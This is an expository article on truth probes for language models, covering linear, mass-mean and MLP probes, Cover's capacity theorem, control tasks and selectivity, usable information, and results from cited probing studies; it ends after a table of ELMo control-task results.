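# Control tasks, selectivity and probe capacity in tests for truth in language models

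## What a truth probe is and what its score leaves open

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true or false, using only the numbers a language model computes while processing that statement. Researchers don't retrain the language model or ask it for an answer. They record its internal numbers for a few thousand statements they already know to be true or false, fit the classifier to some of them, and test it on the rest. Language models often produce false statements, sometimes when the network appears to encode the correct information, so a reliable internal signal of truth would provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's output.

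Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probes for truth followed in the early 2020s. They now often score close to perfect on simple factual statements, but it is much harder to determine what those scores mean.

### From a sentence to an activation

A language model's tokenizer splits the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." into tokens, the units the model works on. Here that gives roughly one token per word and one for the full stop. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) centres its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$.

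Each layer adds something to the vectors it receives. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly adapted, layer $\ell$ performs

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step, Attn, carries information between token positions, and the feed-forward step, FF, transforms each position separately. The vector $h_\ell$ at one token is called an activation, and it is a probe's only input.

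Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Chicago" cannot depend on "Canada" and cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. The full stop comes last, so its activation can depend on everything before it, which is why most truth probes read the final token.

Marks and Tegmark (2024) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, two labelled examples followed by the Chicago sentence and the words "This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true. They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The prediction moved markedly when they copied activations at the city name, at the last word of the statement and its full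 stop, or at the end of the prompt. Activations at the city name encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give, so Marks and Tegmark placed their probes on the full stop, at layer 15 for this model.

### Linear, mass-mean and MLP probes

Write $h$ for the activation and $y$ for the label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

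$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the total for the Chicago sentence came to $-3$, the output would be about 0.05, a confident "false". Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the logistic loss over $N$ labelled statements:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

For a false statement, only the second term counts. An output of 0.05 then adds about 0.05 to the loss, while an output of 0.95 adds about 3, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average training activation from every $h$, drop the constant $b$, and add a penalty on large weights. This leaves a single direction $w$ in activation space, usually called a truth direction.

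The mass-mean probe reaches a direction without any optimisation. It takes the mean activation of the true statements and subtracts that of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h),$$

again with centred activations. Marks and Tegmark proposed it because logistic training can tilt $w$ away from the direction that carries truth whenever some other feature overlaps with it. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training ones, they use $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ measures how activations spread around their own class mean. The correction discounts directions in which statements vary a great deal regardless of truth. It changes the weights, and the probe is still linear.

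An MLP probe puts hidden layers between the activation and the output. With three of them,

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2a_1+b_2),\quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_3a_2+b_3),\quad p=\sigma(w\cdot a_3+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Without that step the layers would collapse into one weighted sum. With it the probe can respond to combinations of features, which a linear probe cannot do. More freedom does not guarantee a better score: in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), MLP probes for truth did worse than logistic regression.

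### The cities statements and how to score a probe

The Chicago sentence follows the pattern of a dataset called cities, which Marks and Tegmark built from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and any city that shares its name with another, and wrote one true and one false statement for each, 1,496 statements in all. They sampled countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in a common country such as "China" would have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well from the last word alone. A companion set, neg_cities, adds "not" to the same kind of statement, which reverses the label without changing the city or the country. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true.

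A probe must be tested on statements it was not trained on. Poulis and colleagues use a slightly larger version of the cities dataset, training on 1,116 statements and holding out 478. A random split like this holds out individual statements rather than whole cities, so the true statement about Chicago may be in the training set while the false one is in the test set.

Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe puts on the right side of a cut-off, normally 0.5. In a balanced set, guessing gives 50%. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Accuracy is 50%, because the 0.4 and the 0.6 both fall on the wrong side. AUROC is 0.75, because the true statement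 scores higher in three of the four possible pairs. An AUROC near 0 deserves more attention than one near 0.5, because the probe then separates true from false statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

### SAPLMA, an early truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced one of the first truth probes, an MLP called SAPLMA with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. With 4,096 inputs, it has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe with a constant. They trained it on activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b for five passes over the data.

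Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, inventions, chemical elements and animals. They trained the MLP on five topics and tested it on the sixth. This is a stricter test than a random split, because what the MLP learns about particular cities doesn't help it classify statements about chemical elements. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. The same MLP trained on vectors from BERT, an older language model, averaged 54%. The difference is some evidence that the MLP's accuracy depended on information in the OPT and Llama vectors, though BERT's vectors may simply have held less information of every kind.

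Azaria and Mitchell also trained their probe, SAPLMA, on random labels. Belinkov records that researchers were already using this kind of control on linguistic probes by 2019. SAPLMA reached 86.4% accuracy on its own OPT-6.7b training data with the true labels, but only 62.5% when the labels were randomly permuted. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the probe lacked the capacity to memorise everything and must have exploited real structure. But they trained it for only five passes, so the result is little evidence of what its million parameters could fit with longer training. The drop from 86.4% on the training topics to 71% on new ones at the same layer may be more telling, because it suggests that part of what the probe learned did not carry over.

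Their test on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b shows why the choice of score matters. The layer-28 probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it was right 64% of the time. Its outputs were generally high, so raising the cut-off to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later reproduced the main results closely and established from the original code that SAPLMA reads the last token. They criticized the data because many of the false statements are absurd, such as the claim that a zebra moves by flying. They found that the probes transferred poorly to more plausible statements generated by the models themselves.

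### Four explanations of a high score

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out cities statements, at least four things could explain the score, and they can occur together.

The network may hold the truth value in a form that a simple probe can read. On this account, the model computes whether the city lies in the country before the full stop, and the activation contains the result. Most people take a high score to mean this. Belinkov notes that researchers have described such scores as evidence of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the words. But as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so the network may not use a truth value that a probe can read.

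The probe may instead have memorised labels. Memorising the labels of whole sentences would not help on held-out data, but memorising which words go with which label can. For example, SAPLMA's chemistry statements include whether each element is a solid, liquid or gas in its standard state. Most elements are solids, and false statements about them have to say "liquid" or "gas". Statements containing "solid" are therefore mostly true, and a probe trained and tested within that topic could score better by learning this association. Testing on a new topic blocks this shortcut for SAPLMA, and the country sampling blocks the equivalent one in the cities dataset, but many datasets have neither safeguard.

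A third possibility is that the activation contains the information needed to work out whether a statement is true, but the probe does the computation. For example, an activation might record whether the city and the country belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". The statement is true if the pair matches and there is no "not", or if the pair doesn't match and there is one. No weighted sum of the two facts gets all four cases right, but a small MLP easily can. A perfect score from that MLP would show that truth can be computed from the activation, which Barez and colleagues distinguish from the network having encoded it.

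Finally, the probe may detect something that only correlates with truth in the dataset, such as how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a cities statement correlates with its truth at $r = 0.85$. On neg_cities the correlation is $-0.63$, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on cities and badly on neg_cities.

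Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that SAPLMA-type probes fail on negated statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to judge probes mainly on data unlike their training set. Poulis and colleagues found that the failure depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on cities is almost perfect on held-out cities statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated statements is about 0. It ranks nearly every true negation below nearly every false one, as one would expect if it detected whether the city and country belong together. In the middle layers the problem disappears. So two probes from different layers of one model can get the same score on cities for different reasons.

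The tests in the table come from different lines of work, and each bears on some of these explanations more than on others.

| Explanation | Tests that bear on it | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised labels | Control tasks, which give each word or entity a random label, and selectivity, the real score minus the control score; shuffled labels | The probe fits random labels almost as well as real ones |
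| The probe computed truth from other information | Linear against MLP probes; learning from few labels; codelength, the bits needed to send the labels, including the cost of the probe; the same probe on an untrained network | Success requires a hidden layer, many labels or a long code, or survives on random weights |
| The probe reads a correlate of truth | Scores that use the text alone; statements on which the correlate and truth part ways, such as negations | The text alone does as well, or AUROC collapses on the new statements |
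| The network holds truth in readable form | All of the above together | A linear probe learns from few labels on the trained network only, and its score survives negation |

Most of these tools address the first two rows, because they were developed out of concern about what a probe can do by itself. They are much less effective at ruling out correlates of truth. A linear probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together could beat its random-label control by a wide margin, fail on an untrained network, learn from a few examples and need only a short code, and still classify "The city of Chicago is not in Canada." as false.

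## Probe capacity: memorising labels and computing the answer

Whether a probe can memorise labels or work out the answer itself depends on probe capacity, the range of labelings or functions it can fit. Capacity depends on the probe's form, how many numbers the activation contains, how many labelled statements the probe has to fit, and regularization, meaning restrictions such as a penalty on large weights.

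A probe's capacity can make its results misleading in two ways. A probe with enough free weights can fit labels that follow no rule, so its accuracy on its training statements is worthless as evidence. A probe of the right form can also carry out a computation that the network never performed, which is harder to catch because the probe gives correct answers on new statements too. Linear probes can memorise labels despite their reputation for simplicity, but they are mostly too simple to compute the answer themselves.

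### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Take $N$ statements, each with an activation of $d$ numbers. There are $2^N$ ways to label them true or false. A linear probe without a constant can fit a labeling if some direction $w$ gives every "true" activation a positive score and every "false" one a negative score. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the labelings for which such a direction exists. His theorem assumes that the activations are in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent: none is a weighted sum of the others. The count is then

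$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

The proof that Orhan (2014) gives in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* adds one point at a time. Start from a labeling of $N$ points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. Otherwise the new point can only go on one side and the old labeling yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labelings count twice:

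$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

We get the sum above by working back to a single point, which can always take either label. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying result to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes cut a space. Capacity can also be pictured this way. Each activation cuts the space of possible weights in two, separating weights that give it a positive score from those that give it a negative one. Each region left after all the cuts corresponds to one labeling that the probe can fit.

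When $N \le d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to $2^N$. The probe can then fit every possible labeling.

This condition holds for many truth probes. Activations in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions. Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on a random 80% of the 2,992 statements in cities and neg_cities combined, or about 2,400 statements. If the activations are in general position, an unregularized linear probe can separate these statements perfectly whether the labels are the real truth values or coin flips. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the activations encode truth. Subtracting the average training activation first, as is common, rules out only two labelings, all true and all false.

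The fraction of possible labelings that the probe can fit drops sharply near $N = 2d$, which is 10,240 statements in this case. By Cover's formula, the fraction is more than 99% for 10,000 statements, exactly half for 10,240, and less than 1% for 10,500. Marks and Tegmark's largest dataset, counterfact_true_false, has 31,960 statements. Perfect training accuracy on a set of that size would mean that some regularity connects the activations to the labels, though that regularity is not necessarily truth.

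Statements built from one template may produce activations that vary in far fewer than 5,120 directions. If the activations lay exactly in a 500-dimensional subspace, the effective dimension $d$ would be 500, and the probe could fit almost none of the possible labelings of 2,400 statements. Real activations are more likely to lie close to such a subspace than exactly in it. In that case a separating direction still exists, but the probe needs very large weights to magnify very small differences.

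Regularization prevents this. Poulis and colleagues train for 1,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Without regularization, as Marks and Tegmark point out in a different context, logistic regression on separable data converges to the separator with the widest margin, so long enough training does find a perfect fit. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit that an unregularized probe can approach, though a regularized one may stay well below it. The mass-mean probe has as many weights as logistic regression, but it cannot adjust them to fit individual statements it gets wrong. Regularization also varies among MLP probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses SAPLMA's design with no weight decay, so the short training is the main limit on fitting.

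### A comparison that the probe can make by itself

Suppose a dataset mentions only two countries, the United States and Canada. Let $c$ be the country a city is in, coded $+1$ for the United States and $-1$ for Canada, and let $s$ be the country the statement names, coded the same way. The statement is true when $c = s$. The network has recalled $c$ from the city's name and read $s$ from the end of the sentence, and its activation contains both numbers, but it has not compared them.

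| Statement | $c$ | $s$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | $+1$ | $+1$ | true |
| Toronto is in Canada | $-1$ | $-1$ | true |
| Chicago is in Canada | $+1$ | $-1$ | false |
| Toronto is in the United States | $-1$ | $+1$ | false |

A linear probe computes $w_c c + w_s s + b$ and answers "true" if the result is positive. To get both true statements right, it needs $w_c + w_s + b > 0$ and $-w_c - w_s + b > 0$, which add up to $2b > 0$. To get both false statements right, it needs $w_c - w_s + b < 0$ and $-w_c + w_s + b < 0$, which add up to $2b < 0$. No choice of weights and bias satisfies all four inequalities, so the probe gets at most three statements right. With $w_c = w_s = 1$ and $b = -1$, it misses only "Toronto is in Canada". If the four cases are equally common, the probe's accuracy is at most 75%.

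This agrees with Cover's count. The constant acts as a third dimension, so a linear probe can fit $C(4,3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labelings. The other two are "the countries match" and "the countries differ".

Even 75% accuracy overstates how well the probe separates true statements from false ones. With $u = w_c + w_s$ and $v = w_c - w_s$, the true statements score $b+u$ and $b-u$, and the false ones score $b+v$ and $b-v$. If $|u| > |v|$, one true statement ranks above both false ones and the other ranks below both. If $|v| > |u|$, each true statement ranks above one false statement and below the other. The AUROC is 0.5 in every case, so the 75% accuracy comes entirely from where the cut-off sits. Without the constant $b$, the probe cannot exceed 50% accuracy.

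Two ReLU units solve the problem completely:

$$p = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(c-s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-c)}{2}.$$

When the countries match, both differences are 0 and the output is 1. When they don't, one difference is 2 and the other is $-2$. ReLU keeps only the 2, so the output is 0. This tiny MLP will also be right about new cities, as long as the network represents their countries, which the probe then compares. The same logical form can arise in real models. In one set-up in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth is the exclusive-or of two features, so no linear readout of those two alone can fit it.

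With more countries, comparing them means adding up products. Let $c_k$ be 1 if the city is in country $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_k$ be 1 if the statement names country $k$. Then

$$t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k s_k$$

is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A linear probe on the separate $c_k$ and $s_k$ can only add a number for the real country to a number for the stated one. For any two countries, the scores of the two matching statements add up to the same total as the scores of the two mismatched ones, so the argument from the four-row table applies to every pair. If all countries are equally common, and false statements name each wrong country equally often, the ceiling remains exactly 75% however many countries there are. A probe can reach it by putting the countries in an arbitrary order and answering "true" unless the stated country comes after the real one. It then gets every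 true statement right, along with half of the false ones.

An MLP can do much better, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_k + s_k - 1)$ equals $c_k s_k$. One hidden unit per country is enough. SAPLMA's first hidden layer has 256 units, more than there are countries in the world.

If the network computes $t$ itself and stores it along some direction, a linear probe can be perfect using that direction alone. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how this could happen in a single-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, in which the second attribute is unreliable when the first is false. Detecting that the first attribute is false therefore helps the network predict the second.

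In the solution that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, attention adds two pairs of terms to the activation. The subject contributes a positive term for its correct attribute and a negative term for itself. The stated attribute contributes a positive term for the subject it belongs to and a negative term for itself. In a true statement these terms cancel, at least in part, and leave a shorter vector than in a false one. A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length, but the next step, layer normalization, divides the vector by its length and so turns the difference into one that the probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalization, this solution has no linear separator at the attribute. As in the toy case, this is because the activation before that step is a term for the subject plus a term for the attribute.

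In the experiments, the network memorised the individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. An MLP probe applied between those two stages could itself compare the recalled attribute with the stated one, and a researcher might conclude that the network already encoded truth.

### The lossless-encoding argument

The worry about computation has a much more general form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, remark that if a representation is a lossless encoding of its input, a probe with enough expressive power and training data can learn any task from it. Applied to truth, the argument runs as follows:

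1. No two texts produce the same activation.
2. The text, together with the facts of the world, fixes whether the statement is true.
3. Therefore some function assigns the correct label to every activation.
4. A sufficiently expressive probe can approximate that function.
5. With enough labelled statements, training will find it.

If all this holds, a sufficiently expressive probe will score highly whatever the network has computed, so its score is not evidence about the network.

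In 2019 the first premise was a plausible assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for standard decoder-only transformers, the type of network used in the models discussed so far. For any two different texts, they treat the squared distance between the last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are suitably smooth, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different activations. They then show that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two texts with the same activation. Exceptions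 require something like quantization, which rounds numbers off, or deliberately identical word vectors.

The theorem applies to both trained networks and networks with random weights, so losslessness is not evidence that a network has learned anything, let alone anything about truth.

The second premise is safe for simple factual statements, and the third follows. For the fourth, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, cite a classic result that an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any function on a bounded region, though it may need a very large number of units. The number of units is a serious limitation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that recovering the text has a single correct answer, and "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

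The recovery method that Nikolaou and colleagues propose rebuilds the text one token at a time, running the language model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation. This requires a copy of the model and the activations at every position, whereas a truth probe has only the activation at one position and a few thousand labels. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final activation alone to future work. So the function in the third step exists, but a probe of realistic size may be unable to represent it.

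### Facts that the labels do not contain

The last premise is the weakest one for truth, because "enough" labelled statements may mean a label for every fact. Suppose a probe is trained on labelled statements about hundreds of cities, but none about Surabaya, and is then tested on "The city of Surabaya is in Indonesia." Neither the text of the statement nor the labels for other cities show where Surabaya actually is.

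If Surabaya were in Vietnam and everything else stayed the same, including the network's weights, the probe would have the same training data and receive the same activation, so it would give the same output. But the correct label would be different. So if probes are reliably right about cities missing from their training labels, this must be because of something in the network, which learned about those cities from its own training text.

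City names follow patterns, so a probe could learn from its training cities that names beginning with "San" tend to belong to Spanish-speaking countries. It could then do better than chance on new cities even if the network had recalled nothing about them. A test using only the text can measure how much such patterns help. The argument also requires researchers to hold out whole cities, which a random split of statements does not do. Holding out a whole topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, is enough as long as the topics don't share facts.

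If an MLP probe passes the test with unseen cities without relying on patterns in their names, the information about each city's location must come from the network. The probe may still be comparing that location with the country in the statement. A linear probe is less likely to make the comparison itself, so if one passes, the activation probably already contains the result or a correlate of it, such as how closely the city and the country are associated.

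The unseen-fact argument fails for arithmetic, because the text already contains everything needed to work out the answer. Marks and Tegmark's dataset larger_than, with statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four," covers all 1,980 ordered pairs of 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each number occurs in 88 statements, so the training labels are enough to work out the order of the numbers. A linear probe can compute this comparison, unlike the comparison of countries, because it only has to add a positive weight for the first number to a negative weight for the second. It needs the network to encode only which numbers they are, not how large they are. The probe's task is easier still in LLaMA-13B, which Marks and Tegmark found does represent the numbers' size linearly, though not on a consistent scale.

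Sums are only slightly harder for a probe to check. One prompt used by Poulis and colleagues contains "13+71=84". If an activation encodes the two terms and the stated total linearly, a linear probe can compute the error, $13 + 71 - 84$. Because wrong totals can be too high or too low, a single cut-off on the error cannot separate them from correct ones. The two ReLU units that compared countries can do so, because they measure how far apart two quantities are. An MLP probe could therefore compute for itself whether such a sum is correct.

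Researchers can make this less likely by mixing in statements for which the same computation gives the wrong result. For example, the dataset smaller_than reverses the relation in larger_than, so a probe that only subtracts one number from the other gets it backwards. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the true and false statements of the two datasets separated in opposite directions, as they would if the most prominent feature were the difference between the numbers. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the statements separated in the same direction. Transfer to an unrelated topic is better evidence. In both models, probes trained on larger_than and smaller_than together were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A rule about the order of numbers couldn't help with those statements, so the probes must have picked up something more general.

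### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the power of expressive probes. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once one has the activation. In a balanced set of true and false statements, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe's average loss in bits on new data can never be less than $H(T\mid R)$ in expectation. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information. With a loss of 0.3 bits the activation must carry at least 0.7 bits about truth, and with a loss of 0.1 it must carry at least 0.9. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. On this view there is no difference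 between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They also criticise selectivity on the ground that it penalises memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that perfect probes would provide insights about language, not about representations. For truth, a perfect probe would show which statements are true. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can add to the information that $X$ carries about $T$: for any function $f$, $I(T;f(X)) \le I(T;X)$. An activation is a function of the text, so it cannot hold more information about truth than the text does. If the encoding is lossless, the text is also a function of the activation, and the two amounts are equal. For clear factual statements, both are then 1 bit, whether or not the network has been trained. A perfect probe would therefore measure something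 known in advance.

Their experiments show that actual probes are far from perfect. They compared vectors from BERT, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word, for predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory the BERT vectors contain at least as much information. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one that did best on validation data, yet BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such reversals to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and call for a rigorous account of ease of extraction. This seems the right reply to their own recommendation to use the most powerful probe available. The interesting property of an activation is how hard it is to read truth from it, and using the most powerful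 probe hides that difficulty.

Pimentel and colleagues name one possible exception to the lack of such an account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each label $y$. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach, or approach:

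$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

With $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ for the lowest loss without any input, the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include predictors that ignore the input, so the result is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

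The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage. In their example, an encrypted message carries exactly as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computation, but any realistic reader can use that information only after decryption. The two-country case is similar. When the four statements are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest loss has all its weights at zero and gives every statement a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, so the usable information is zero, even though a linear probe with different weights reached 75% accuracy.

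| The activation contains | Mutual information with truth | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLPs with two ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| $c$ and $s$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $c$, $s$ and their product $cs$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The mutual information stays the same when the network multiplies $c$ by $s$, but a linear probe can use none of it before this step and all of it afterwards. A researcher studying truth in a network would want to detect this change, which an MLP probe does not detect.

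Usable information has to be estimated from a limited number of statements, so memorising is again a problem. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the true value and an estimate from training data. One term in the bound measures how flexible $\mathcal{V}$ is, and the other shrinks as the number of examples grows. With an unregularized linear probe that has 5,120 inputs and is trained on 2,400 statements in general position, the estimate from the training data would be a full bit for any balanced labels, including random ones. Limiting the size of the weights can help a great deal, because for one kind of linear prediction the bound then depends on the length of the vectors and the number of examples but not on the number of dimensions.

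The definition leaves the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ open. One reason to choose linear probes is that later layers read the activation through linear maps, so they can easily use linearly decodable information. But the feed-forward step in each layer also contains a nonlinear function, and could compare $c$ with $s$ much as the two-unit MLP does. Linear usable information is therefore evidence about whether the network has made the comparison by a given layer, but a value of zero would not rule out the network making it in the next layer.

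## Control tasks and selectivity as first defined

A probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorising, because most of the words in them also appeared in its training data. Suppose a network distinguishes nouns from all other words but doesn't distinguish verbs from adjectives. If its activations also identify the word they came from, a probe can learn from its training labels that "bring" is a verb and "blue" is an adjective. It will then tag both correctly in new sentences, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network distinguishes verbs from adjectives. John Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem in an essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, that accompanied his 2019 paper with Percy Liang. In that paper, Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can score this way by training it on labels that it can only memorise.

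### One random tag for each word

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text hand-labelled with 45 tags. To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word type (distinct word in the vocabulary). They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so that the control labels had roughly the same mix as the real ones.

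Every occurrence of a word then keeps the tag drawn for it, whatever its role in the sentence. If the draw for "run" comes out as "adjective", then "run" counts as an adjective both in "a long run" and in "they run". With $x_i$ for the $i$-th word of a sentence and $C(v)$ for the tag drawn for word type $v$, the control label is

$$y_i^{\text{control}} = C(x_i).$$

A new probe of the same design is trained on the same activations with these labels, and its accuracy is measured on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

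$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have randomness and structure. Randomness means that each word type's label is drawn independently. The network cannot have learned these labels during training, because nothing about a word or its neighbours predicts the word's label. Structure means that the label depends only on the word type, so a probe can learn a word's label from some sentences and apply it in others.

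If labels are shuffled across individual occurrences, a word has no fixed label, so no probe can do better than chance on held-out data. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) uses labels shuffled this way and therefore scores the probe on its training set. This score measures how many separate examples the probe can memorise. A control task tests the more specific ability to recognise a word from its activation and recall an arbitrary label for it.

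The method also works for dependency edge prediction, which has a different kind of output. The probe has to identify the word on which each word depends grammatically, so its answer is a position in the sentence. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

### The highest possible control score

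A probe cannot know the random tag of a word that never occurred in its training sentences. Let $u$ be the share of words in the test text whose type is missing from the training text, and let $m$ be the share of those words that happen to carry the most common tag. The best strategy is to recall the tag of every familiar word and guess the most common tag for the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A_{\max} = (1-u) + um = 1 - u(1-m).$$

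Brants (2000), in *TnT*, found that 2.9% of the words in test portions of the Penn Treebank did not occur in the other nine-tenths of the text. If an eighth of those words have the most common tag, the ceiling is $1 - 0.029 \times 0.875$, or about 97.5%. Hewitt and Liang divided the text differently, so this figure only approximates the ceiling for their experiment.

The formula also shows that a control task stops being useful when every word type in the test text is new, because $u$ is then 1 and the ceiling drops to $m$, which is what guessing achieves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia, a family of open language models. Some of the paper's probes predict statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appears in both the training and the test set. The paper scores these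 probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The control probes scored below 0, so subtracting their scores made selectivity higher than the score on the real task. That selectivity figure is not evidence against memorising, because memorising could not have helped on sequences the probe had never seen.

### The experiment on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model that computes an activation for each word from the whole sentence. It has two layers that combine information from different words, and they used the first for most of their experiments. The training set had 39,832 sentences. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, and some restricted versions.

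| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

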